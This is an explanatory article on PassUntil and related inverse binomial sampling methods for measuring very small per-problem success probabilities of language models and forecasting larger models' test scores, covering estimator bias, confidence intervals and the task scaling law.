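# Forecasting Task Success from Small Models by Measuring Per-Problem Success Probability (PassUntil and Related Methods)

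## Why can a test score of zero hide real progress?

PassUntil is a method for measuring how often a language model solves a problem that it nearly always gets wrong. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to forecast, from small models, how well a larger model of the same design will do on a test. A small model that scores zero on the test may still produce a right answer once in ten thousand tries. If that rate climbs steadily as models grow, researchers can measure it on several small models, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend the curve to a larger model before it is trained.

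Small models' scores on ordinary tests are a poor basis for forecasting how a large model will do, because scores often stay at or near zero across a range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### From tokens to a test score

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, the same model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every try gives the same answer.

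A test consists of problems and a grader, the procedure for deciding whether an answer passes. HumanEval, a programming test from OpenAI that Hu and colleagues used, has 164 problems. Its grader runs generated code against several unit tests (small checks of what the code does), and the code must pass all of them. Sums and short factual questions are usually graded by exact match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the target string and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of problems passed, normally with one answer per problem.

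A model's solve probability on a problem is the chance that one sampled answer passes, under a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. A single answer is weak evidence of this probability, because the model will usually fail the problem whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.0001. Accuracy estimates the average solve probability over the test, which works well when that average is 0.4 and badly when it is 0.0004.

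### Loss falls smoothly

Loss, the other common measure of a language model, needs no grader. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. If the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Loss therefore reflects small gains in probability even when the model is still far from producing the right text.

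In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, $L = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts (excluding the embedding tables that represent tokens and positions), and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%, but the relation held over six orders of magnitude in $N$, which makes loss convenient to forecast.

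Taken literally, the formula sends loss to zero for a big enough model, which cannot happen on real text, because some of what people write next is unpredictable. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics problems and used a scaling law with a floor:

$$L = cN^{-a} + L_0$$

The constant $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the data that no model can remove. The other term is the reducible loss, and its logarithm plotted against $\log N$ is a straight line. Hu and colleagues start from this version and credit it to Kaplan and colleagues, whose own formula lacks the constant. Nobody knew the value of $L_0$ for natural language, and Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest language models of the day.

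Developers still watch loss closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, which carries the same information as loss, as a common yardstick for AI companies. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn skills such as writing code. Hu and colleagues point out that a loss figure, such as 1.0, also does not translate directly into a test accuracy, such as 0.2.

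### Test scores jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of these jumps, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a plot, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it.

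Their best-known example is three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as the total computation used in training grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion. Multiple-choice questions showed a similar pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

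Under this definition, whether an ability is emergent depends on forecasters' methods as well as on the models. If someone finds a way to measure small models that would have let forecasters predict the later rise, the ability is no longer emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, even though no model has changed.

Wei and colleagues noted that exact match on long answers may disguise a series of compounding small improvements as a jump. To check, they computed the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among the small models whose scores were near random, so these models were getting better at the tasks while their scores stayed flat. But the loss did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would jump. They also tried graders that award partial credit on three of the tasks, and the scores still jumped. They concluded that exact match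 was at best an incomplete explanation, since many of the jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right.

### What 100 problems can register

Hu and colleagues consider a test's resolution, the smallest difference in solve probability that it can detect. With 100 problems and one answer to each, the only possible scores are multiples of 0.01. Suppose a model has a solve probability of 0.001 on every problem. The chance that all 100 answers fail, giving a score of zero, is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. Any other score is at least 0.01, which is ten times the true solve probability. A model with a solve probability of 0.0001 scores zero in about 99% of tests, so a tenfold improvement from 0.0001 to 0.001 will usually leave the score at zero. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass at a solve probability of 0.001, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers.

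We should expect rates this low whenever an answer has many parts and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the chance of getting each token right rises evenly from one model to the next.

| Chance per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that a 100-problem test gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
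| 0.3 | 1.20 | 7 | 0.000006 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 | practically none |

A plot of the test scores will most likely show zero, zero, a few per cent and then about 35%, even though nothing sudden happened to the models. The largest relative gain came at the start. Raising the per-token success probability from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the chance of a fully correct answer by about 165, compared with about 12 for the step from 0.7 to 0.9. The later gain looks like a breakthrough because the earlier one doesn't show up in the scores.

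### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of arithmetic as a general explanation for emergent abilities. They assume that the loss per token, $L$, falls smoothly with model size $N$, for instance as a power law. The probability of the correct token is then $p = e^{-L}$. If all $T$ tokens of an answer must be correct, accuracy is about $p^T$, which turns upward sharply when plotted against $\log N$, and more sharply for longer answers. But the expected number of wrong tokens, about $T(1-p)$, declines gradually.

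The formula $p^T$ treats the tokens as independent draws with the same chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the tokens are not independent, and in an appendix that the error rate per token is not constant in practice. They keep the approximation because its curves resemble the published ones, but the success rate it gives can be far from the true one. Suppose a test has ten-token answers, and the chance of success per token is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half. The average chance is 0.5, for which the formula gives a success rate of 0.001. The true rate is 0.17, nearly all of it from the easy half.

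Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outsiders query, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers, after two worked examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped sharply as model size increased. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, and the improvement became gradual.

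They also kept the original metric and generated more test problems. On the larger test, every model in the family scored above chance, even the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, much as $p^T$ predicts. The small models' earlier scores of zero had hidden small positive success rates. This result matters more for forecasting than the rescoring does, because the grading was as strict as before.

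They had no access to other companies' models, so for a wider survey they used published BIG-Bench results. They flagged possible jumps with a score that compares the total change in performance across model sizes with the typical change between neighbouring sizes. At most five of the suite's 39 preferred metrics showed any. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the two metrics are in BIG-Bench, since a metric used throughout the suite will appear in most jumps whatever their cause.

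Multiple-choice grade needs a separate explanation because it doesn't involve a long chain of tokens. The grader gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model's probability for the correct option can therefore rise for a long time before it overtakes the strongest wrong option and the score changes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a hidden score that grows smoothly, say as $a \log s + b$ with scale $s$, while the benchmark records only whether that score has crossed a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a question with two outcomes is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right one.

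Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps by changing how they scored models. As small image-compression networks grow, their reconstruction error shrinks smoothly. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks appeared to gain an ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues still found jumps under partial credit, but two of the metrics they used were BLEU and ROUGE, which compare runs of words in the output with runs of words in the target. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues indicate that both metrics are themselves sharp. BLEU can even give zero to a three-word output identical to its target, because the output has no run of four words to match. These findings weaken the evidence from partial credit but don't eliminate it, since Wei and colleagues also used BLEURT, which the simulations leave out.

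An earlier version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed abilities, and says the paper does not show that language models cannot have others. The weaker claim seems sensible, because *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points that persist under continuous metrics.

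### Another metric, or a finer measurement

Schaeffer and colleagues describe two ways to detect progress that a score of zero hides. The first is to score the same answers on a more graded scale, such as edit distance. The second is to keep the strict metric and collect enough answers to measure very small values of it. Both turn a flat line at zero into a slope, but only the second does so for the quantity the evaluator originally cared about.

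Hu and colleagues reject switching to a smoother metric because people who use a model to write code want to know whether the code works, and a program that is nine-tenths right fails its unit tests. They also argue that smoother metrics cannot explain the sudden rise in strict ones like exact match. This is a little unfair, because $p^T$ does explain such a rise. The practical objection is stronger. A forecaster who knows that the next model will get half its tokens right still does not know its exact-match score, which could be 0.001 or 0.17 depending on how the errors fall across problems. A problem may also have several correct answers, or one answer may be written as several different token sequences. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can build the string "123" from at least three.

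Hu and colleagues also seek more resolution, but they get it by sampling many answers to each problem instead of adding problems. Schaeffer and colleagues needed more problems, and a computer can generate unlimited new sums for arithmetic. Programming tasks with reliable unit tests are much harder to find. Hu and colleagues found success rates on the order of $10^{-5}$ in their small models, and at that rate an evaluator who asks each problem once would need about 300,000 problems to be fairly sure of at least one pass. Repeated sampling provides the same number of attempts with a short test. It also gives a separate solve probability for each problem, which a test of any length cannot do with only one answer per problem.

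Sampling more answers to each problem helps detect small improvements only when random guesses rarely pass. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question passes a quarter of the time, and the resulting noise hides any small improvement. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict PassUntil to tasks where random guessing scores zero. On those tasks, the method keeps the same problems and grader but samples answers to each problem until a small fixed number, such as one, have passed.

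## How does PassUntil measure a very small chance of success?

An ordinary test fixes the number of answers and counts the passes. PassUntil fixes the number of passes and counts the answers. For each problem, the evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Choose the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of passes to wait for ($r$) and a cap on the number of samples.
2. Sample one answer from the model and grade it straight away.
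3. Repeat until $r$ answers have passed or the number of samples reaches the cap.
4. If $r$ answers have passed, report the PassUntil score, $PU = r/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples it took.

If $r = 1$ and the first pass comes on the 4,000th answer, PU is 1/4,000, or 0.00025. The score for a whole test is the average of PU over its problems.

Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 to reduce computation. They capped sampling at 10,000 answers per problem on HumanEval and at 100,000 on their other tasks, which come from BIG-Bench. PassUntil works with any grader that returns pass or fail. For example, they suggest counting an answer as a pass if GPT-4 judges it better than GPT-4's own answer.

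### The pilot study

Before building the method, Hu and colleagues checked whether small models ever solve problems that seem beyond them. They tested four openly available models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B from the research group EleutherAI and OPT-350M and OPT-1.3B from Meta, whose names give their approximate number of parameters. The models attempted two BIG-Bench tasks: naming the film that a row of emojis describes (Emoji Movie) and working out a date from a short description (Date Understanding).

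The researchers sampled 1, 100 or 10,000 answers to each problem and counted the problem as passed if any was right. For comparison, they used beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable complete answer it finds. With 10,000 samples, the models passed most problems, though some passes may have been lucky guesses.

This result shows that a model's solve probability on a hard problem is often above zero, but it gives little information about how far above. A model with a solve probability of 0.001 is almost certain to pass at least once in 10,000 tries, and so is a model with a solve probability of 0.01. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how many tries each model took to pass, which PassUntil records.

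### Why the number of samples varies

The evaluator could instead take the same number of samples for every problem and report the fraction that pass. Hu and colleagues object that it's hard to choose a number that fits the compute budget and is still large enough for the hardest problems.

Biologists had the same difficulty long before language models. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, Haldane (1945) considered someone who counts 1,000 blood cells to estimate how common one type is. If the estimate is 20%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than necessary for many purposes. If the estimate is 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, which is too large to distinguish the result from an estimate of 2%. Haldane pointed out that the relative error depends on how many cells of the rare type are found. To reduce the relative error to 10%, the biologist must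 find about 100 of them, however many other cells that means counting.

PassUntil samples a model's answers to a problem until a set number of them, $r$, are correct. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. It takes $r/p$ samples on average, where $p$ is the probability that a single answer is correct. With $r = 2$, that means four answers at $p = 0.5$ and 200,000 at $p = 0.00001$. Harder problems get more samples on average, so the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which problems are hard.

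### Why r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate

Hu and colleagues prove that $r/K$ is the maximum likelihood estimate of the solve probability, meaning the value of $p$ that makes the observed $K$ most probable. The proof treats the answers as independent draws with the same chance of passing, which is reasonable when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. For sampling to stop at exactly $k$ answers, the last answer must pass, and the other $r-1$ passes can fall anywhere among the first $k-1$. The probability of this is

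$$P(K=k) = \binom{k-1}{r-1}\,p^{r}(1-p)^{k-r}$$

which is the negative binomial distribution. To find the best $p$ for an observed $K$, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to $p$ and set the result to zero:

$$\frac{r}{p} - \frac{K-r}{1-p} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r}{K}$$

An evaluator who decided beforehand to take 4,000 samples and saw one pass would get the same estimate of 1/4,000. Over many repetitions, however, the two procedures' estimates behave differently, and using maximum likelihood does not guarantee that they behave well.

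### The scores are too high on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. PU is biased upwards, and with $r = 1$ the bias is large.

Take a problem with $p = 0.001$ and $r = 1$. Once in every thousand runs, the model's first answer passes, and PU is 1. Those runs alone add 0.001 to the average score, which already equals the true value. Runs that end on the second answer add nearly 0.0005, runs that end on the third add about 0.00033, and so on. The total is

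$$E[PU] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

or about 0.0069, nearly seven times the truth. With $r = 2$ the problem is much milder, because a very high score requires two early passes. The average is then about double the true value when $p$ is small.

| True solve probability | Average score, r = 1 | Ratio to truth, r = 1 | Ratio to truth, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
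| 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00092 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00012 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

These figures ignore the cap on samples, which has little effect. At $p = 0.00001$, a cap of 100,000 samples lowers the $r = 1$ ratio from 11.5 to 11.3 if runs without a pass count as zero. The change is small because the overestimate comes from runs that pass early.

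A forecaster wants to know how fast success grows from one model to the next, but a bias that is worse for weaker models understates that growth. Suppose the solve probability rises 10,000-fold across a family of models, from 0.00001 to 0.1. The average $r = 1$ score rises only about 2,200-fold, so the curve looks too flat on a plot of log success against log model size.

Hu and colleagues make their forecasts from a different plot, of $\log(-\log PU)$ against the logarithm of model size, and there the bias has the opposite effect. Suppose three models, each larger than the last by the same factor, have true solve probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0032 and 0.056. These lie on a straight line on this plot, and extending it gives 0.24 for the next model up. The average $r = 1$ scores are 0.00012, 0.018 and 0.17. These lie almost perfectly on a steeper straight line, which gives a forecast of 0.46,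 nearly twice the true value. If an evaluator then measures the fourth model in the same way, its score will average 0.45, so the forecast will wrongly appear accurate.

The results above are long-run averages. A single test of 100 very hard problems usually overestimates the chance of success by a factor of about six, because the earliest passes are too rare to appear in most tests. The bias also matters less when a forecaster fits a separate curve to each problem, because half of all $r = 1$ scores on a single very hard problem are below 1.44 times the true value, however small that value is.

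### An unbiased alternative

The fix is simple if $r$ is at least 2. Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) contains a proof that

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{K-1}$$

is unbiased. The proof multiplies each possible value of $\hat p$ by its probability. The fraction cancels against part of the binomial coefficient, since

$$\frac{r-1}{k-1}\binom{k-1}{r-1} = \binom{k-2}{r-2}$$

Each remaining term is $p$ times the negative binomial probability for $r-1$ passes in $k-1$ answers. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the average is $p$.

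If the second pass comes on the 4,000th answer, PU is 2/4,000, or 0.0005, and the unbiased estimate is 1/3,999, or about 0.00025. An evaluator who already waits for two passes can remove the bias without sampling more answers.

With $r = 1$, there is no useful fix. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) describes a 1959 theorem that identifies which quantities have an unbiased estimate under this kind of sampling and gives the formula for it. Applied to $p$ with $r = 1$, the theorem gives an estimate of 1 if the first answer passes and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to testing a single answer and ignores all later samples.

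### One or two passes leave a wide margin of error

The estimate is still imprecise after the bias is removed. If the first pass comes on the 4,000th answer, a 95% confidence interval for the solve probability runs from about 0.000006 to 0.0009, so its upper end is nearly 150 times its lower end. Sampling until the second pass ($r = 2$) reduces that ratio to about 23.

Waiting for more passes makes the estimate much more accurate. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010) reports that when $r$ is at least 3, the average squared error of the unbiased estimate, relative to $p^2$, is below $1/(r-2)$ for every $p$. So with ten passes, the typical error is at most about 35% of the true value. With $r = 2$ there is no such limit, and the typical error is about 2.4 times the true value at $p = 0.001$ and 3.2 times at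 $p = 0.00001$. Mendo and Hernando also worked out the fewest passes that guarantee a chosen accuracy. An evaluator needs 17 passes to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value with 90% confidence. At $p = 0.001$, that takes 17,000 samples on average, compared with 1,000 for a single pass.

Hu and colleagues' choice to stop after one or two passes is easier to defend for a whole test than for a single problem, because averaging over 100 problems cuts the random error tenfold. But averaging does not reduce a bias that all the problems share, so the choice between $r/K$ and $(r-1)/(K-1)$ matters more as the test gets longer. Researchers who use inverse binomial sampling for rare events in computer simulations usually want an interval as well as an estimate, and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews ways to construct one.

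### Estimating the logarithm directly

Scaling plots use the logarithm of the solve probability, and an unbiased estimate of $p$ does not give an unbiased estimate of $\ln p$. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, found a way round this while working on a different problem. They wanted to know how well computer models of human behaviour explain the choices people make in experiments. For each choice, they ran the computer model until its output matched what the person had done. This is the PassUntil procedure with $r = 1$, and their estimate is

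$$\widehat{\ln p} = -\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

or zero if $K = 1$. Its average is exactly $\ln p$ for every value of $p$. If the first pass comes on the 4,000th answer, the estimate is $-8.87$, which corresponds to a solve probability of 0.00014, while $r/K$ gives 0.00025. The standard deviation never exceeds 1.28, however small $p$ becomes, so a typical error is a factor of 3.6 or less. Mendo gives the version for more passes, in which the sum starts at $1/r$ and the variance stays below $1/(r-1)$. With five passes, a typical error is then a factor of about 1.6.

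No method that takes a fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of $\ln p$. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain why with the example of a slot machine. After 100 losing bets, a gambler can tell that the chance of winning is probably low, but not whether it is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to keep playing, but it is large on a logarithmic scale.

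This estimate suits forecasters who fit a curve to each problem, but taking a second logarithm, as Hu and colleagues do in their plot, brings back some bias. Forecasters who fit one curve to the average score should average the unbiased estimates of $p$ and then take the logarithm.

### What happens at the cap

A cap on the number of samples keeps an evaluator from sampling forever on a problem the model cannot solve. The cap also limits how small a chance of success the method can measure, so the "infinite resolution" in the title of Hu and colleagues' paper is not literally true when a cap is used.

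PassUntil has limited resolution, as an ordinary test does, but its limit is at a much lower solve probability. At $p = 0.00001$, the chance that 100,000 samples contain no pass is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%. Under the lower HumanEval cap of 10,000 samples, that chance rises to about 90%. If a sample does pass and $r = 1$, the score is at least 1/10,000, which is ten times the true probability.

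A run with no passes still gives an upper bound on the solve probability $p$. If $p$ were above 3 in 100,000, the chance of 100,000 failures in a row would be below 5%, so 3 in 100,000 is a 95% upper bound. After 10,000 failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If a model never passes any problem in a task, the failures together give a tighter bound on its average solve probability. Hu and colleagues' two smallest models never passed a problem on two of the BIG-Bench tasks, which have 20 problems each. If every problem ran to the cap of 100,000 samples, each model failed two million times per task, and the 95% upper bound on its average solve probability is about 1.5 in a million.

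Results with no passes are hard to include in a fit because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Leaving those problems out biases the average upwards, because it keeps only the runs that got lucky. It is better to record each result as "no pass in 100,000" and fit the curve by maximum likelihood, so that each such problem contributes the probability of 100,000 failures to the likelihood.

*Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) offers a more realistic goal for capped sampling. The estimate must be close to the true probability in either relative terms (within 50%, say) or absolute terms (within 0.00001, say). An evaluator can meet this standard with a finite number of samples, whereas a purely relative standard rules out any cap because some $p$ will always be too small to produce a pass in time.

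### Comparison with a fixed number of samples

For the same average number of samples, drawing a fixed number often estimates the solve probability more accurately than waiting for a set number of passes, provided that the evaluator can guess roughly how large the probability is. Suppose $p = 0.001$ and the evaluator draws 2,000 samples. The fraction that pass is an unbiased estimate with a typical error of 71% of the true value. Waiting for two passes also takes 2,000 samples on average, but the unbiased estimate $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of samples drawn, has a typical error of about 240%. The gap nearly closes with more samples. At 10,000 samples, the typical error is about 32% for the fixed number and 35% for waiting for ten passes.

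Fixing the number of samples in advance works badly when the guess is wrong. If $p$ is 0.00001, there is a 98% chance that none of the 2,000 samples will pass. If $p$ is 0.5, nearly all of the 2,000 are unnecessary. A test usually has problems of both kinds. How best to divide a sampling budget among them is a separate question.

The evidence favours sampling until the first pass when estimating the logarithm of a success probability. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this on three models of human behaviour, the simplest of which described how people judge whether a striped pattern tilts left or right. Sampling until a match generally gave more accurate estimates of the models' parameters than taking a fixed number of samples, when both used the same number on average. They didn't test language models, and they used at most about a hundred samples per estimate on average, but the statistical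 problem is the same.

### Did Hu and colleagues always stop at the first or second pass?

Some of the published numbers don't fit the procedure. Hu and colleagues list their models' PassUntil scores on one easy HumanEval problem and one hard one, and one of these scores is 0.796875. With $r = 1$, the only possible scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With $r = 2$, they are 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Neither value of $r$ can give a score between 2/3 and 1.

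But 0.796875 is exactly 1,275/1,600, and every other score in the table is also a multiple of 1/1,600. The researchers most likely took 1,600 answers per problem for these measurements and reported the fraction that passed. They may instead have generated answers in large batches and counted every pass in a batch, which would produce the same pattern on easy problems. Hu and colleagues promised to release their evaluation scripts, but there seems to be no public copy to check.

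If the scores in that table did come from a fixed 1,600 samples, they don't have the bias in $r/K$, but they are much coarser than the stated cap of 10,000 implies. A model with a 0.0001 chance of solving a problem would score zero on it about 85% of the time.

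## How do measurements on small models become a forecast for a larger one?

Forecasting from small models requires a formula for how success changes with size and a family of models that differ in little except size. Hu and colleagues trained two such families, each with seven models of 0.036 to 2.45 billion parameters. They trained one family on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Within each family, the models had roughly the same proportions at every size. The researchers fitted their formula to the six smaller models and used the largest, which they call the 2.4B model, to check the forecast.

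Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubled the data. The number of parameters, $N$, therefore stands for both, and the fitted curve holds only for models trained at the same ratio. To cover other ratios, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with a separate term for the amount of data.

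### From the loss on each token to the success of an answer

The derivation starts from the loss scaling law, $L = cN^{-a} + L_0$, which describes the average loss over a large body of text. Hu and colleagues assume that every token of a correct answer has its own version of the law, with its own constants $c_i$, $a_i$ and $L_{0i}$. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the model gives token $i$ the probability $\exp(-c_iN^{-a_i} - L_{0i})$. Multiplying over the whole answer gives

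$$P(\text{answer}) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i c_i N^{-a_i} - \sum_i L_{0i}\Big)$$

Each probability in this product is conditional on the earlier tokens, so the product, unlike the formula $p^T$ in the mirage argument, doesn't treat the tokens as independent. It requires sampling at temperature 1, where the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities.

Three assumptions reduce the expression to two constants:

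1. One correct answer is so much more likely than all the others that its probability is nearly the whole solve probability.
2. A good enough model could always pass, so the irreducible loss $L_{0i}$ is zero on every token of that answer.
3. The loss falls at the same rate on every token, so all the $a_i$ equal a single exponent $a$.

The result is the task scaling law, in which $c$ is the sum of the $c_i$:

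$$PU = \exp(-cN^{-a})$$

Under this law, multiplying $N$ by $2^{1/a}$ halves $-\log PU$, which is the same as taking the square root of $PU$. With each such increase, a solve probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, then 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75. On ordinary axes this looks like a long flat stretch, a steep climb and a levelling off. The factor is smaller when $a$ is larger, so models with a larger $a$ improve faster.

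### How far to trust the assumptions

Hu and colleagues' derivation assumes that a single token sequence dominates. This conflicts with their own case for repeated sampling, which is that the probability of a known solution is generally not enough to calculate a solve probability, because other sequences can also pass. The assumption may be nearly true for a date in a fixed format, but it is hard to believe for a Python function, since renaming a variable gives a new token sequence that passes the same tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of valid paths to a solution is probably exponential.

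The assumption of no irreducible loss is also doubtful. A model that predicted human code perfectly would reproduce programmers' mistakes as often as programmers make them, so its samples would sometimes fail. Krajewski and colleagues make the same assumption, reasoning that the best possible accuracy is 100%, but they also offer a version with a lower maximum accuracy for tests that contain mislabelled questions.

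Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues kept an irreducible term when they fitted the Pythia models' pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem and training compute as the measure of scale, the term was about 2. Taken at face value, this means no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above $e^{-2}$, or 14%. When they used parameters and training tokens instead, the term was 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. Neither ceiling can be a property of the problems, since GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), although GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set. An irreducible term fitted to weak models seems to be a poor guide to what stronger ones can do.

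There is direct evidence against a single exponent for all tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) tracked the loss on individual tokens as language models grew, and found that it fell abruptly on some and gradually on others. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), as its title indicates, favours the explanation that the overall curve is smooth because models learn different tokens at different scales, rather than because each token's loss follows a power law.

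These violations would bend the predicted curve in different directions. Compared with the task scaling law, irreducible loss and unequal exponents both slow progress at larger sizes, while having many correct answers can speed it up. Suppose 1,000 programs all pass, each with probability $\exp(-cN^{-a})$. While those probabilities are small, the total is 1,000 times the probability of any one program, and $-\log PU$ is $cN^{-a} - 6.9$. Subtracting a constant from a shrinking quantity makes it shrink proportionally faster. Because these errors may partly cancel, a good fit to the task scaling law is not evidence that the assumptions hold. I would treat the law as an empirical formula with a suggestive derivation, much as Krajewski and colleagues treat their own formula, which they say they cannot explain mechanistically.

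### The log-minus-log plot

Taking logarithms twice turns the task scaling law into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log PU) = \log c - a\log N$$

A researcher plots $\log(-\log PU)$ against $\log N$, fits a straight line to the small models' results, extends it to the larger model's size and converts the value there back to a probability. The line slopes downwards, with slope $-a$, because better models have a higher solve probability and therefore a smaller $-\log PU$.

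This plot compresses large relative differences between low solve probabilities. With natural logarithms, a solve probability of 0.00001 is plotted at 2.44, 0.001 at 1.93, 0.1 at 0.83, 0.5 at −0.37 and 0.9 at −2.25. A hundredfold improvement from 0.00001 to 0.001 therefore moves a point by only 0.51, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 moves it by 1.88. Measuring 0.003 when the true probability is 0.001 moves the point by just 0.17, so the plot looks tidy even when the measurements at the low end are poor. But the real improvement between two weak models also covers a short distance on the plot, so a small displacement from measurement error can change the slope a lot.

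### Two HumanEval problems by hand

Hu and colleagues list scores for one easy HumanEval problem, number 24, and one hard one, number 20. Problem 24 has a score of 0.3625 for the 0.5B model and 0.797 for the 1.5B model. Problem 20 has scores of 0.000625 and 0.008125 for the same two models. Their exact sizes are 0.499 and 1.542 billion parameters, and the target model has 2.45 billion.

For problem 24, $-\ln PU$ falls from 1.015 to 0.227, a factor of 4.47, while $N$ grows by a factor of 3.09. The exponent is therefore

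$$a = \frac{\ln 4.47}{\ln 3.09} = 1.33$$

The target is 1.59 times as large as the 1.5B model, so $-\ln PU$ should fall by a further factor of $1.59^{1.33}$, or 1.85. That gives 0.123, so the forecast is $e^{-0.123} = 0.88$.

For problem 20, $-\ln PU$ falls from 7.38 to 4.81, so $a$ is only 0.38. The same steps give $-\ln PU = 4.04$ for the target, so the forecast is $e^{-4.04} = 0.018$.

If the listed scores come from 1,600 answers per problem, as their values suggest, the 0.5B model passed problem 20 once. If it had passed three times, its score would have been 0.001875, the exponent would have dropped to 0.24, and the forecast would have been 0.013 instead of 0.018. A better score for the small model lowers the forecast because the improvement from small to large then looks slower. One pass and three passes are hard to tell apart, because a model that averages three passes in 1,600 answers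 gets one or none about 20% of the time.

The forecast changes by only a quarter for a threefold change in the data because the target is close in size to the measured models. For a model ten times larger than the target, one pass leads to a forecast of 0.18 and three passes to 0.08.

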